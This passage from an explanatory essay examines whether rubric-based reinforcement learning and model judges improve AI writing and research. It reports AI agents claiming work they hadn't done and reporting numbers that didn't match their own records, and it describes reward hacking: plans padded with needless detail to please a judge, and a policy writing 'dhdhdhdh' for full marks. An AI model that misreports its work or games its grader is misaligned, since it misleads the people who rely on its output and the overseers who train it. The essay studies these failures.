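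A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and graders compare the finished documents. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index counts only if the whole result is good enough to hand to a client. This may be why agents scored only 2.5% on the index in late 2025, around the time that Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched professionals on GDPval. We can't tell from that score whether progress since then has been slow.

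The writing scores don't rise steadily. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than Claude Opus 5 on stories. On sections of scientific papers, Anthropic's three models scored 9.1, 8.3 and 9.4 in order of release. Each new model beat the last only on sections of Wikipedia articles, where the scores were 6.1, 7.6 and 8.2. The models had to write those sections from just a title and a heading, so a model that knows more has an advantage. Small differences on this test may mean little, though. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes Meta's September figures, in which GPT-5.6 scored 7.9, while the later technical report gives it 8.9.

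### Research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer judgement task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

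The agents did well on the parts of the work that a computer can check. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced code that reproduced their results. They overcame every obstacle except one software bug, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets and finished with more than half of their budget unused. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

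Those AI reviews matter for training because a reliable reviewer could supply the reward. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. In the notation used earlier, $f$ seems to be low, but nobody has measured $t$.

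The evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers produced nearly all the same failures.

Newer systems also failed a related test. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose a total of 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents, which saw these conditions in advance, wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that didn't match its own records.

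GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, and the next best agent passed on six. But Astra was also the judge, so self-preference could have improved its result. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, yet it didn't produce a single acceptable paper, even by its own grading. The lack of an answer key can't be the only reason, because a paper also took the agents about 14 hours on average, and missing one condition was enough to fail.

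### Research plans graded by experts

These tests don't reveal what training on rubrics contributes. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, ran one of the few training experiments that ended with a large expert study. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans:

1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts a research goal, a rubric of ten features that a good plan for that goal must have, and a reference plan.
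2. The policy sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the original policy, which can see the rubric and the reference plan, checks each item. An item counts only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.
4. The share of items satisfied, minus a penalty of 1 for breaking the format rules, is the reward for GRPO.

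The judge therefore has no information that the policy lacked at the start, except for what the rubric and the reference plan contain. That information comes from researchers who had already completed the project.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans that a model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts reviewed the plans for each goal, spending 45 minutes each. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for 2. The plans' average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training.

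The gain on this independent measure is real but modest. It covered about a fifth of the distance to full marks, while R1-Zero's gain on the AIME covered about three quarters. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Goel and colleagues, because they started from a finished assistant while R1-Zero started from a base model, and because experts seldom give a 10.

The experts' separate verdicts show where the gain came from:

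| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The trained model lost on feasibility, which its judge also assessed poorly. During training, the judge's marks for the plans' efficiency rose, while those from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 fell. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at around step 120, as the plans filled with unnecessary detail, so the team used the version from step 100. The gain holds up under independent measurement, but it stopped growing after a small fraction of the 10,400 steps for which R1-Zero trained.

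Goel and colleagues also report relative improvements of 12% to 22% on goals from medical papers and recent preprints, as judged by a jury of three frontier models. On the machine learning plans, the jury's agreement with the experts' consensus had a kappa of only 0.297, so the medical result is much less certain than the result of the expert study.

### Writing graded by its authors

Meta's writing study began with a failure of model judges. Li, Jin and colleagues removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. When the same two models compared the replacements with the originals, they preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the AI-written section won every time.

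The rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should contain. A replacement introduction that squeezed in the whole paper met these criteria, whereas the original authors had left things out on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had the same flaw. However, the study assumes that the originals are better. No human readers compared the two versions, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the AI-written sections.

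To correct the grading, the team used the original human-written sections as a kind of answer key. One model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics to make the human sections score higher than a model's. On five papers held back from this process, the human sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's before the revisions and up to 2.76 points higher afterwards. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

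One result suggests that such rubrics pick up more than superficial signs of human authorship. The human lead over GPT-5.6 fell from 1.39 points for well-written papers to 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones.

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 graded the results:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best frontier model |
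| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The gain on stories is as large as any in mathematics, but the test used the same learned rubrics as the training and changed only the judge. The paper sections were scored with three sets of rubrics, and the table shows each model's lowest score. One set was not used in training, and on that set the policy's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5.

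Continued improvement required new rubrics. After the first round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round that included the new rubrics reversed the drop. The rubrics also did not capture changes in style. In stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the originals. A program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation reduced the average to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

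The human evidence is 38 blind judgements by the researchers. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers knew which faults the training had targeted and may have recognized the trained model's style. They also didn't compare the trained model with a frontier model or with the original text, so the only evidence that it writes better than Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the rubrics.

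### The manufactured key, transfer or a better base model

A better score on a judgement task can have at least three causes. The developer may have trained the model with rubrics and model judges, the model may have carried over skills from mathematics and code, or the developer may have started from a better base model. The 35-point rise on GDPval could come from any mixture of these.

Comparisons before and after training show that manufactured keys have some effect of their own. Goel and colleagues also tested which parts of the key matter, using a policy with 4 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. The full method raised the share of satisfied rubric items from 12.0% to 29.7%. The policy reached 20.9% when trained without the rubrics for each goal, and 19.8% when trained without the general guidelines. Each part seems to account for about half of the gain, though the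 test used both parts, which puts a policy trained on only one of them at a disadvantage. Training the policy to imitate reference plans lowered the score to 3.4%.

Gains from training with exact checks carry over less dependably to judged tasks. DeepSeek-R1's training on reasoning raised its AIME score but lowered its ArenaHard score. Li, Jin and colleagues also found mixed results. They trained Qwen models on ordinary programming tasks, with tests as the reward, then had them repair software over several turns with a simulated user. A judge decided whether each repair was correct. The share of successful runs rose from 6.0% to 17.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters but fell from 34.9% to 27.1% for one with 27 billion.

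When the team rewrote the same kind of programming tasks as conversations and kept the tests as the reward, the two models reached 20.6% and 38.5%. Models can therefore learn a skill that looks like a matter of judgement from exact checks, if the training tasks require it. Here the skill was working with a person whose requirements emerge gradually. A developer might make more progress by building such tasks around an existing check than by writing rubrics for open-ended tasks.

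The same experiment directly compared a model judge with an exact check. The team normally chose conversations for training the smaller model by running the candidate solutions against the tests. Replacing the tests with a model judge that had access to the correct solution cut the average score from 34.0 to 25.0, which was below the 28.2 reached by dropping the conversations altogether. On single-turn programming problems, the policy scored 36.8 before any training and 28.0 after training with the judge.

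There is also some evidence of transfer in the other direction, from rubric training to tests with exact answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model improved on GSM8K, MATH and two versions of the science test GPQA, although none of the test questions came from those documents. Because these tests have exact answers, a lenient judge can't explain the improvement. However, a model may gain on such tests by learning to write fuller answers, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 has much more room to improve than a current frontier system.

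Goel and colleagues found that gains transferred between judgement tasks. Training a model on medical research goals improved its research plans in machine learning by 15%, and it improved plans for recent preprints more than training on preprints did. The model can't have learned much about machine learning from medical papers, so it probably learned what graders generally look for in a plan. The researchers describe their method as drawing out abilities the model already had.

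A better base model can outweigh the gains from rubric training. The jury rated GPT-5's plans much higher than those of Goel and colleagues' trained model. On Wikipedia sections, GPT-5.6 scored more than twice as high as Meta's trained policy, although as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it had never trained on those rubrics. Rubric training seems to help most when the model already has the necessary knowledge but uses it poorly, as when it writes an introduction that says too much.

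### The case for expecting larger gains

Li, Jin and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning is already good enough to produce superhuman writing, and that only the reward needs to improve. Good human writing is abundant, so a developer can build a reward from it without hiring experts. Jason Weston, one of the study's senior researchers, went further and announced in September 2026 that "we've solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown. "AI slop" is a common name for bland machine-written text.

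The Wikipedia result is an obvious problem for that claim, though the researchers attribute it partly to a weak judge. A deeper problem arises once the policy writes as well as the humans, because the method looks for criteria on which human text beats the policy's text and stops when it can't find any. In mathematics, an answer key remains just as accurate when the policy surpasses every human. Meta's policy scored above 10 on the learned rubrics, but the method doesn't show whether such text is better than the original or only fits the rubric better.

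In a talk, Scale AI argues more broadly that progress has been fast where answers are easy to check and slow in areas like research planning and strategic decisions, so the next thing to improve is evaluation and rewards. It recommends rubrics that change during training, which it says beat fixed human-written ones and reduce reward hacking when scores are already high. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, give the best reason for caution. Even after training with a strong judge, the model's answers lost to the original model's when the panel judged them without the rubric.

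### The case against

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024, doubts that reinforcement learning generalizes. He thinks researchers use it to help models do well on evaluations, which doesn't make them better at the wide variety of other tasks, according to The Information's late 2025 article *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*. If he is right, this would explain why models did so well on GDPval but failed at nearly all freelance projects, and why agents that excelled at engineering wrote papers that the experts rejected.

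The best evidence against the claim that nothing carries over from one task to another comes from controlled experiments. A model trained on medical plans wrote better machine learning plans, and one trained on document rubrics got better at mathematics. But these gains are small or of unreported size, and the tasks resemble each other, so it is unclear whether enough carries over.

Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, criticised model judges in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a policy trained against such a judge will almost certainly find answers that it scores too highly. He described a run in which the reward suddenly became nearly perfect because the policy had begun writing "dhdhdhdh" partway through its solutions, and the judge gave these full marks.

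Goel and colleagues' experiment is a partial answer to him. Their policy had also begun to get undeserved high scores from its judge, but a stronger grader exposed the problem, and they stopped training in time to keep a gain that experts confirmed. That works for a 30-billion-parameter model, but the developer of the world's best model has no stronger grader except people. Sutskever and Karpathy were both speaking before the systems of 2026 appeared, but those systems' success in mathematics doesn't answer either objection, because mathematics has exact checks and is one of the subjects developers evaluate most.

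A third argument concerns the amount of computation that training requires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can have to produce a million words or word fragments on a long task to receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. By its estimate, reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training. Rubrics help only a little, because the total score on ten equally weighted criteria has 11 possible values and so carries at most 3.5 bits.

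The number of bits is a poor measure of their value, however. R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored answers carried at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, less than a megabyte, which was enough for its large gain on the AIME. The argument is more persuasive for long projects, where each attempt is expensive. Each agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study spent roughly $1,000 on the model. At that price, 5.3 million attempts would cost more than $5 billion, excluding the cost of grading the papers.
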